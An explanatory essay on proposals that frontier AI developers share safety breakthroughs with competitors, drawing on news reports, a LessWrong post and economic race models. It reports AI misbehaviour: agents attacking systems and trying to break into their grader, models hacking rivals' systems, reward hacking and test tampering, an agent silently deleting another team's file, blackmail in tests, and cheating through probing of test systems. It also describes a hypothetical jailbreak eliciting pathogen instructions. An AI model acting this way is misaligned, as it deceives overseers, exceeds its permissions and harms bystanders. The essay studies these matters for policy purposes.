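# Proposals to make frontier AI developers share safety breakthroughs with their rivals

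## What would be shared, and with whom

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI systems and compete for customers, staff and investors. Each also researches how to make its systems safe and keeps some of that research to itself. Under a number of proposals, a company that discovered a markedly better way to make AI safe would share it with its competitors. It might do so because it had promised to, because the law required it, or through an industry body or government intermediary.

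These proposals address situations in which, for example, one developer has learned how to stop its models from deceiving the people who supervise them, but a rival with equally powerful models has not. The public bears the risk from both companies' models, yet the first developer has little commercial reason to share the knowledge that would make its rival's models safer.

Similar safety failures happen at different companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should behave as if the OpenAI incident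 had happened to it. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta had become the third major developer to disclose that one of its models broke into another company's systems during safety testing. It is unclear whether an earlier warning from the other two would have prevented Meta's incident.

Competence also varies a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, ranked Anthropic first overall and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But a company may fail because it declines to spend money on practices it already knows its rivals use, and sharing would not change that.

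### How developers make a model safer

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, so California's SB 53 uses it to define which developers the law regulates. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using a very large amount of computing power.

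Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous quantity of text and other data through it and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of behaving. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding it for completing tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment of AI, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. Developers also do much of their safety work at this stage, so the same notes and files can contain both safety techniques and commercially valuable information.

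Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. A coding model is slightly misaligned if it is supposed to fix a program but instead edits the test so that the broken program passes. Safeguards are barriers around the model: filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limits on who may use it, and monitoring for suspicious activity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers now layer safeguards during training, at release and afterwards, so that one failure does not lead to harm.

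A safety breakthrough is a new finding or method that makes advanced AI much less likely to cause serious harm. It may be a technique that makes a model safer (a safety method) or facts about attacks, flaws or dangerous capabilities (threat information), such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The difference matters because a company can usually share threat information with a rival without revealing how its own methods work.

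### What can pass between companies

Suppose a developer finds that its coding model cheats in the way just described, and then finds a fix. The developer could share any of the following with a rival, listed roughly in order of how much each reveals about the developer.

1. A warning: our model has learned to fake its test results, so check yours. The rival learns that the danger exists and little else.
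2. A test, meaning the set of tasks on which the cheating shows. The rival can now examine its own models, and can also see what the sender worries about.
3. A result: how often the sender's model cheated, and how far the remedy brought that down.
4. A described method, detailed enough for a capable team to attempt the same change to its own training.
5. Code and data, which spare the rival most of the work of reconstruction and expose a good part of how the sender builds its models.
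6. The practical know-how of staff: which settings matter, which obvious approach wasted three months. Much of this never reaches paper, and it moves when people talk or change jobs.

The order is only rough, because the subject of the information matters as well as its form. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after he left Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) says that frontier companies' most closely guarded facts include their base models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text, and how fast those losses improve. Although these are only numbers, a competitor can use them to judge how well training is going. OpenAI published its own without any assurance that others would follow. Zarkesh interprets this as an act of good faith, though he allows that OpenAI may have expected to gain from it.

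### Recipients

The familiar way to share a safety breakthrough is to publish it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as part of Anthropic's founding rationale, because once one company publishes a technical safety innovation, others can adopt it. But publication reaches criminals, hostile states and reporters as well as rivals, so a company may have good or bad reasons to withhold from the public something it would tell a competitor in private.

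California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. Even if the office learns of a failure the day after it happens, a competitor with the same flaw won't know about it unless someone passes the information on.

Sharing with selected rivals gives the knowledge directly to companies that can use it, but the effect depends on which companies are included. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety problems, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That group includes none of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's index.

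The remaining possibility is to share through a broker, such as a clearinghouse, which takes in information from several companies, checks or filters it, and passes it to the others. CGTN (2026) reported in June that a US executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which companies would join voluntarily.

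Outside evaluators could end up spreading safety knowledge between laboratories almost by accident, because someone who has worked inside two of them is well placed to notice that one lacks what the other has. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes companies' fear that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals, and a measure under discussion that would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it could also keep safety knowledge from spreading this way.

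### Degrees of obligation

The weakest arrangement is a promise, such as the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says it creates no legally binding rules. A signatory that broke such a promise would damage its reputation, though perhaps not by much.

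A club agreement obliges members to share with one another, and the club can expel a company that receives information but never shares its own. The existing example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading AI companies exchange some safety information.

An even stronger option is to make sharing a condition of some benefit, such as a government contract or legal protection. A company could still refuse, but it would forgo the benefit. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Jordan Mills, 2026) summarises a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that comes close to this. The bill would give AI companies that share threat information a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restrains collusion between competitors.

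A sharing duty would legally require frontier AI developers to give safety findings or methods to their competitors. SB 53 already imposes duties on these developers, but those duties are owed to the public and a state office.

Who receives safety information and whether a company must share it are separate questions, though they are often confused. A company could voluntarily promise to publish its methods, or be legally required to disclose them only to a regulator. Sharing is also separate from the pace of development. Two companies could exchange all their safety methods and race as hard as before, or agree to slow down without exchanging anything.

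### Three cases

These distinctions are easier to handle with something concrete in view. The three cases that follow are imaginary, though each has real relatives.

In Case A, a security team discovers that wrapping a forbidden request in a certain pattern of text makes its company's model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. The team tries the pattern on three competitors' public models, and it works on two. The team would be sharing threat information, which takes minutes to send, reveals almost nothing about how the sender trains its models, and loses its value to attackers once every company has blocked the pattern. Publishing it before then would help attackers. Even *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that argues for far more openness, makes an exception for working attacks on released models.

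In Case B, researchers build a set of staged situations in which a model has botched a task and has the chance to hide it. Their newest model often does. They suspect that competitors' models would too, and the test would let those competitors find out. Sharing it carries some risk, since a later model that has met the test in its training data may recognise it and behave well for the occasion. The result, meanwhile, embarrasses whoever reports it. One reply to the LessWrong post recalls that when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles vilified Claude, and Anthropic suffered for its candour. (Another reply blames Anthropic's presentation, which that commenter took to describe a feature.)

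Case B has a cooperative precedent. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this exercise as a demonstration that such companies can work together. In this kind of exchange, a developer can learn how its model performs on a rival's test without the rival sharing the test.

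In Case C, a team changes how it rewards a coding model during post-training, and the model stops tampering with tests. Customers also like the model better because it now solves problems it used to fake. The change is therefore a dual-use method, one that improves both safety and the product. Warning a competitor about test tampering would help it little, since it probably already knows that its own model cheats. It needs a description of the method, and perhaps the code and a conversation with the people who made it work. Sharing these would also give the competitor a product improvement.

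### What stays inside the companies

Proposals to compel or encourage sharing assume that companies hold something back. The LessWrong post is the most direct attempt to find out whether they do. Its author is confident that frontier companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why.

The evidence for the first claim comes from people who have worked at OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who also worked there, said that OpenAI does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk (human extinction or something comparable), but conceded that he may be unusually good at ignoring pushback. The two statements are compatible because French-Owen was writing mainly about practical matters such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons. Steven Adler, another former employee,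 however, met resistance when his work drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher told the author that OpenAI had made it harder over the years to get approval to publish, especially for a paper that presents a problem without a solution.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, a category much wider than safety. Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly liberal approach to publishing. One recalled a policy of publishing safety research even at commercial cost, but both said that some work stays unpublished, partly because writing it up takes time.

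This sample is small and informal, as the author admits, and some of the witnesses are anonymous. It supports the claim that unpublished safety work exists, but it doesn't show how much there is or how much of it matters. The author leaves measuring publication rates to future work.

The claim about motive is mostly inference. The post coins the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial gain, and lists possible motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. It might also hide a remedy that is too expensive to use, so that nobody can ask why it isn't using it. These incentives are plausible, but the post doesn't document any decision they drove, and its author thinks more mundane causes, such as lack of time, probably explain most unpublished work.

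One commenter objects that customers will not pay extra for a supplier whose models are less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because that risk falls on everyone whichever supplier they choose. On this view, keeping a safety breakthrough secret would be profitable only if it also prevented everyday failures. The author replies that catastrophic risks and everyday failures often occur together. For example, a model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is both an ominous sign and a nuisance to the customer. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the pressure to withhold is strongest in Case C and weak in Case A.

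The post's best evidence of motive comes from another industry. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people interviewed at driverless-car companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge and were therefore reluctant to share crash data. Some also feared that the data would reveal how their machine-learning systems worked. The parallel is useful but probably overstates the case for AI. A driverless-car company needs safety knowledge to enter the market, because it has to demonstrate safety before it may put its cars on the road. The post notes that developers of language models face no such requirement.

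Evidence from 2026 is firmer, though it concerns information about risk more than remedies. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a study of loss-of-control risk by METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. The companies could redact what they had supplied at their own discretion, and for months only a small group within METR could see all of it. METR had to tie every question to misalignment in advance, and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

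Reuters reported the same friction in October. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators, but two people familiar with the talks said the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A third person said that what companies regard as vital intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that, in reply, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to redact disclosures about test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety.

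Employees' warnings also stay inside the company until someone talks to a reporter. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

None of these accounts identifies a working safety method that one company had and a competitor lacked. That may be because such cases are rare, or because companies have kept them secret. The LessWrong post suggests finding out by having auditors, under a confidentiality agreement, review all of a company's safety research and certify whether the company shares what is critical. METR's experience suggests that this would require much more access than evaluators had in 2026.

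## The case for sharing, and its effect on safety research

The argument that frontier developers should give their safety breakthroughs to competitors depends on five claims:

1. A catastrophe at one company would harm everyone, including the other companies.
2. Some companies lack safety methods that others have.
3. Those methods would work on the recipients' models.
4. The recipients would use them.
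5. Sharing would not cause some other harm that cancels the benefit.

Few people would dispute that a large enough catastrophe harms everyone. There is only limited, mostly indirect evidence that companies lack each other's methods and could use them. Most theoretical work on sharing is about the harm it might do.

### Shared harm

A pathogen designed with one company's model would infect the other companies' staff and customers too. Smaller accidents also reach bystanders. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds detail to Amodei's account of the OpenAI incident in July. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The target of the attack was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI confirmed its part.

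Rivals share less of the harm from everyday failures. If a coding model fakes its test results, the customer who relied on them suffers, and a rival may win that customer's business. Shared harm is therefore a strong reason to share the jailbreak in Case A, but a weaker reason to share the training method in Case C. That reason would be stronger if test tampering is an early form of something worse, which it may be. Faisal reports that in August, Anthropic researchers found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

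Even where the harm is shared, a company has too little reason to prevent it, because it pays the whole cost of making its model safer while most of the benefit goes to others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* adds that fierce competition may distort how companies weigh the benefits and drawbacks of being careful. It points out that OpenAI worried in its Charter about a late-stage race that left no time for adequate precautions.

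### Missing knowledge or different priorities

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing safety test results for models from many developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying whatever scores the work without properly doing it. The model in Case C does this when it tampers with tests. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each one cheated. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

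The table gives some of the results, from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
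| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The results are imprecise because they come from only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order among the leaders is uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 is much larger than this uncertainty. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

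Google DeepMind's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the gap between OpenAI's results and those of Google DeepMind and xAI doesn't show that only OpenAI knows how to stop reward hacking. Google DeepMind may have spent less effort on its Flash model, since Flash is its name for its faster, cheaper models. Or it may have learned something between Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4, as Anthropic may have done between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the difference is effort, a rival's method would change little, because Google DeepMind already knows how to reduce reward hacking. If the difference is recent learning, then companies do discover useful things at different times, and sharing could save the slower ones some months.

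Research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers some support for the second reading. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and think the cause lies in developers' training and alignment techniques. One company can teach another a better technique, but a company might also knowingly keep one that encourages cheating because it is cheap or produces impressive scores.

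No company leads on everything. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI likewise found that each model did especially well or badly on particular parts of its tests. If differences in knowledge explain even some of this variation, most companies can both contribute to sharing and benefit from it.

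The claim that companies lack what others have is strongest for tests, as in Case B. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying of the same exercise that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the useful ones. Two competent teams will therefore think of different tests even if they know the same things about training.

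### Whether a method transfers, and whether anyone uses it

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions against cheating work on 22 frontier models, which makes it a rough test of whether a fix works on other companies' models. The models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three conditions: no warning against cheating, an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and a list of prohibited behaviours with a threat of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

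Despite this average, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest instructions, and four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the remaining cheating also changed form, from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. A recipient would therefore have to test a shared remedy on its own model before relying on it. An instruction is about the easiest remedy to transfer. The method in Case C would probably transfer less well, because a change to post-training depends on the recipient's data, rewards and starting model.

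A recipient may also decide against a working method because it makes a model too slow, expensive or weak. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that safer designs can reduce performance. For example, a model that reasons in words people can read is easier to supervise, but one that doesn't may perform better. The document recommends measuring this trade-off on realistic tasks and then trying to reduce the safer design's disadvantages. So a sender could help most by sharing the method along with its effects on speed, expense and ability.

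Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one. Someone inside the receiving company also has to argue for the method, and colleagues with deadlines may resist.

A company that is behind may be the least willing to adopt a slower, safer method. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with the maximum private risk varied across three treatments. Falling behind pushed participants towards the unsafe choice. They were individuals in a simplified game, so the result is only suggestive about companies with boards and lawyers. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a duty to share safety breakthroughs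 would help much unless companies were also required to use them or rewarded for doing so.

### Free-riding on a rival's research

If the recipients use what they receive, each company has a reason to let its competitors do the research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) provides a standard economic model that shows when this free-rider objection holds.

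Two firms sell the same product. The price is a − bQ, where Q is their combined output, so a is the highest price anyone would pay and b is how fast the price falls as output rises. Each firm starts with a cost of A per unit. If a firm does an amount x of research, its own unit cost falls by x and its rival's falls by βx, where β is the spillover, the share of the benefit that reaches the rival. Research costs γx²/2, so each further unit of research costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce.

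Solving the production stage first gives each firm's output, where x is its own research and y is its rival's:

output = ((a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y) / 3b

A rival's research lowers the firm's costs through the spillover, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor. When β is below one half, 2β − 1 is negative and the rival's research hurts the firm overall, while a β above one half means the research helps the firm.

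If each firm chooses its research to maximise its own profit, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If the firms choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

Take a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. The formulas then give the following results. (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin assume that β lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the rows for no spillover and full spillover are limiting cases.)

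| How the firms choose research | Spillover | Research by each firm | Cost reduction each enjoys | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | None | 2.86 | 2.86 | 10.2 |
| Separately | Half | 2.22 | 3.33 | 14.8 |
| Separately | Full | 1.43 | 2.86 | 16.3 |
| Jointly | None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Jointly | Full | 4.00 | 8.00 | 20.0 |

The free-rider objection is partly correct, because full sharing cuts research by half, from 2.86 to 1.43. But each firm benefits from both firms' work, so it gets the same cost reduction as before while spending less on research. A half spillover does better still, because the firms keep more of their incentive to do research and also receive some of each other's results.

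The large gain comes when the firms share everything and also decide together how much research to do. Each then does 4 units and benefits from 8. A sharing duty alone would at best move companies from no spillover to full spillover, and each would still decide separately how much research to do. To get the larger gain, they would need something like a joint research programme. Joint decisions without sharing make matters worse, because each firm's research only takes business from the other, so both profit by agreeing to do less.

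Both firms gain if both share, but the same arithmetic shows why a company might refuse to go first. Suppose both do 2.86 units of research but only one shares its results. The sharing firm's profit falls from 10.2 to 2.9, while its rival's rises to 30.2.

In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) wrote that general, early-stage research tends to spill over more than applied development, and that members of a cooperative agreement learn more from one another than outsiders do. Full spillover requires perfect communication and full use of the results, for example through integrated laboratories. Few plausible sharing arrangements between AI companies would come near that. A bare warning transfers very little of what the sender learned, while code and conversations between staff transfer much more.

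The model has only two firms, one round of research and results that everyone can predict. For AI safety, its most serious omission is the shared risk of catastrophe. A firm in the model never benefits simply because its rival improves, whereas an AI company is safer when its rival's models are safer.

This omission could change the conclusion. If three companies each contribute a third of the total danger, and one discovers a method that halves the danger from any model that uses it, the total falls by a sixth if only the discoverer uses the method and by half if all three do. Sharing therefore triples the protection that the discoverer gets from its own research, which is a reason to do more. But the discoverer also gains from whatever its rivals find, and may prefer to wait for them. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a company thinks it would lose in a catastrophe and how much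 it expects its rivals to discover, and the 1988 formulas include neither factor.

### Sharing capabilities ends the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more recent model that includes the shared catastrophe. The model covers three companies during what the paper calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. More capability research brings the company to the end of this period sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the probability of a catastrophe that would wipe out what all three companies stand to gain.

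The racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, they put 0.06% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 69 months, with a probability of catastrophe of about 6%.

To explain the gap, Gan calculates how much danger another month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Danger here is cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. For racing companies the threshold is

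Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (their impatience), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 comes from each company counting only its own third of the danger its speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. Under the common rule, one of the companies wins the prize whatever pace they share, so the threshold is only 0.25%.

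Gan then supposes that every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can get ahead, so moving faster no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. All the companies also work from the same frontier, so each bears the whole danger that its research adds. They therefore slow to the pace that the common rule would set, even though nobody imposes it.

This result applies to capability findings, meaning knowledge of how to make models more powerful. It doesn't show that sharing safety breakthroughs ends the race, because companies that shared every safety method but kept their capability research private would still have the prize to compete for. A dual-use method such as the one in Case C is partly a capability finding, so it falls somewhere in between. Gan notes that even publishing capability findings would fall short of the ideal in practice. Any delay gives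 the publisher a head start, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The numbers should also be treated with caution. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes this split their best choice. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it holds only if computing power keeps doubling every six months for nearly six years and companies are willing to accept almost any delay. If the common rule can add at most 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

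The model also holds each company's research share constant over time, ignores revenue from customers during the period, and assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of only 5% to 10%, though a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the future in general. The finding that private leads make companies hurry is more believable than any particular number of months.

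### Safer methods and riskier choices

If a safety method makes fast development less dangerous, a company may respond by developing faster. This response, called risk compensation, could cancel some or all of the benefit of sharing. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, introduces the problem with a thought experiment. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. AI might still not become safer, because companies may now build powerful systems that they would previously have thought too risky, including some on which the method fails. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes only that technical safety research may not be enough by itself, and says such research can still reduce risk in several other ways.

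The effect of help on safety also depends on who receives it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that cheaper computing power can make the outcome safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power increases. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. A safety method isn't money, but one that saves effort also frees resources that the recipient can put into performance, so a club of moderately careful companies that shared only among themselves could do similar harm.

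In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. Suppose safety research becomes 25% more productive at every company, which is roughly what sharing good methods might achieve. If the companies kept to their old pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the probability falls to 44%, compared with 32% at the old pace. That last case may understate the effect of racing, because the companies have by then reached the maximum amount of capability research that the model allows.

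In this model, risk compensation cancels at most about a third of the benefit, which is a reason to expect less from sharing rather than to oppose it. A separate agreement on pace could prevent this loss, but it would have its own legal problems. Redwood Research also describes an opposing effect. If each additional gain in usefulness is worth less to a developer than the last, the developer will be willing to give up more usefulness for safety as its models become more capable.

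Risk compensation also depends on what the companies share. Blocking the jailbreak in Case A gives companies little reason to train a larger model. The test in Case B might even slow its recipients down, since a company that discovers its model hides mistakes learns that it is in more danger than it thought. Risk compensation is a concern mainly for methods like the one in Case C, which make a company more confident in a stronger system.

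### The race to the top

Amodei believes that good safety practices can spread without compulsion, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Publishing methods is one part of it, and recruitment is another. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

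If he is right, the free-rider objection is much weaker, because a company that gives away a method gains recruits and reputation. A legal duty to share might reduce that reward, since a company earns less credit for generosity when the law requires it. Amodei doesn't use the race to the top to argue against regulation. The same essay proposes five elements of a federal law, including embedded evaluators and limits on speed, but none would require companies to give safety methods to competitors.

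The evidence is mainly his experience as a chief executive, and the mechanism he describes works best on practices that outsiders can see. A candidate can praise a published policy, but not a training method the company has never disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages its competitors to do the same. He doesn't think the recruiting effect makes up for this if even Anthropic's standards are inadequate.

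Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence on the others, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to lead.

Public rankings such as Gray Swan's could strengthen the voluntary approach by showing customers which agents cheat, but they also show that this approach has left large differences between companies. If xAI could have adopted published methods against reward hacking and chose not to, requiring OpenAI to share more methods would probably change little, and customer pressure or a minimum standard would do more. A sharing duty makes the most sense if OpenAI has kept private the methods that brought GPT-6.2 Astra down to 0.8%.

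## Promises to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI has promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing with a rival and help it instead. This is a bigger sacrifice than sharing in return for praise or a better public ranking, which a company can do while still competing. This assist clause is in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the company first published in April 2018, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

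The clause responds to OpenAI's worry about a late-stage race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

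### What the words cover

A "project" could be a company, a university laboratory or a government programme, in any country. The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned", but it presumably means sharing the Charter's aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely and not concentrating power. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude more than a result. A company can worry a lot about safety and still train a model that breaks into someone else's systems, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

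OpenAI could go on racing against a careless leader, because the clause applies only when the company in front is already fairly careful. A race is least dangerous then, but the clause could still help, because even a careful leader hurries if a rival is close behind.

"Stop competing" might mean leaving the chatbot market, halting the training of larger models, or just giving up the attempt to reach AGI first. It isn't a promise to slow down, since the leader might move faster with OpenAI's help. "Assisting" could mean sending staff, lending computing power, handing over OpenAI's models or passing on safety research. Safety research would make the leader's system safer, while computing power might mainly speed up its development.

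The Charter also contains a less famous promise that is closer to sharing safety breakthroughs. OpenAI commits to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community, and expects sharing such research to matter more as it publishes less of its other work. This promise applies now because it has no trigger, but it also has no deadline or named recipients, and OpenAI could keep the promise by publishing only the safety research it chose to share.

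### Two readings of the trigger

The suggested trigger depends on what "success" means. On one reading, a project succeeds if it builds AGI within two years, even if others do too. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of doing so and OpenAI has a 70% chance. The rival meets the numerical condition even though OpenAI is ahead, so OpenAI would have to help a company behind it or decide that the words "before we do" rule that company out. If two rivals each had a 60% chance, OpenAI might have to help both, even though they compete with each other.

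On the other reading, a project succeeds only if it builds AGI first, so at most one project can have a better-than-even chance. Suppose three companies are exactly level and it is certain that one of them will build AGI within two years. Each has a one-in-three chance of being first, so none meets the condition, and all three keep racing. This is the kind of race the clause was meant to prevent, but the clause would take effect only after one company had pulled well ahead.

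OpenAI gave the trigger only as an example and could agree to a different one. Someone would still have to estimate the probability, and the best evidence of a company's progress is among the information it guards most closely. The leading company might have to show a competitor its training results before it had any assurance that the competitor would help.

Leaving the details to case-by-case agreements made sense in 2018, when nobody could know who the leading project would be, but it means the companies would have to negotiate everything important late in the race. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the two companies dropped a deal to probe each other's models after it had reached the contracts stage. They did test each other's models in 2025, so Ehsan goes too far in describing a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape.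 Still, combining two companies' research would be far harder to negotiate than a round of tests. It might also need relief from antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei has already sought such relief for looser coordination.

### Help for the company in front

Most proposals for sharing safety breakthroughs would have a company with a better method give it to companies without one. The assist clause instead has a company that is behind in the race help the leader. This makes sense if most of the danger comes from the first AGI, because the leader's precautions then matter most. It helps much less if the danger comes from many companies' models at once.

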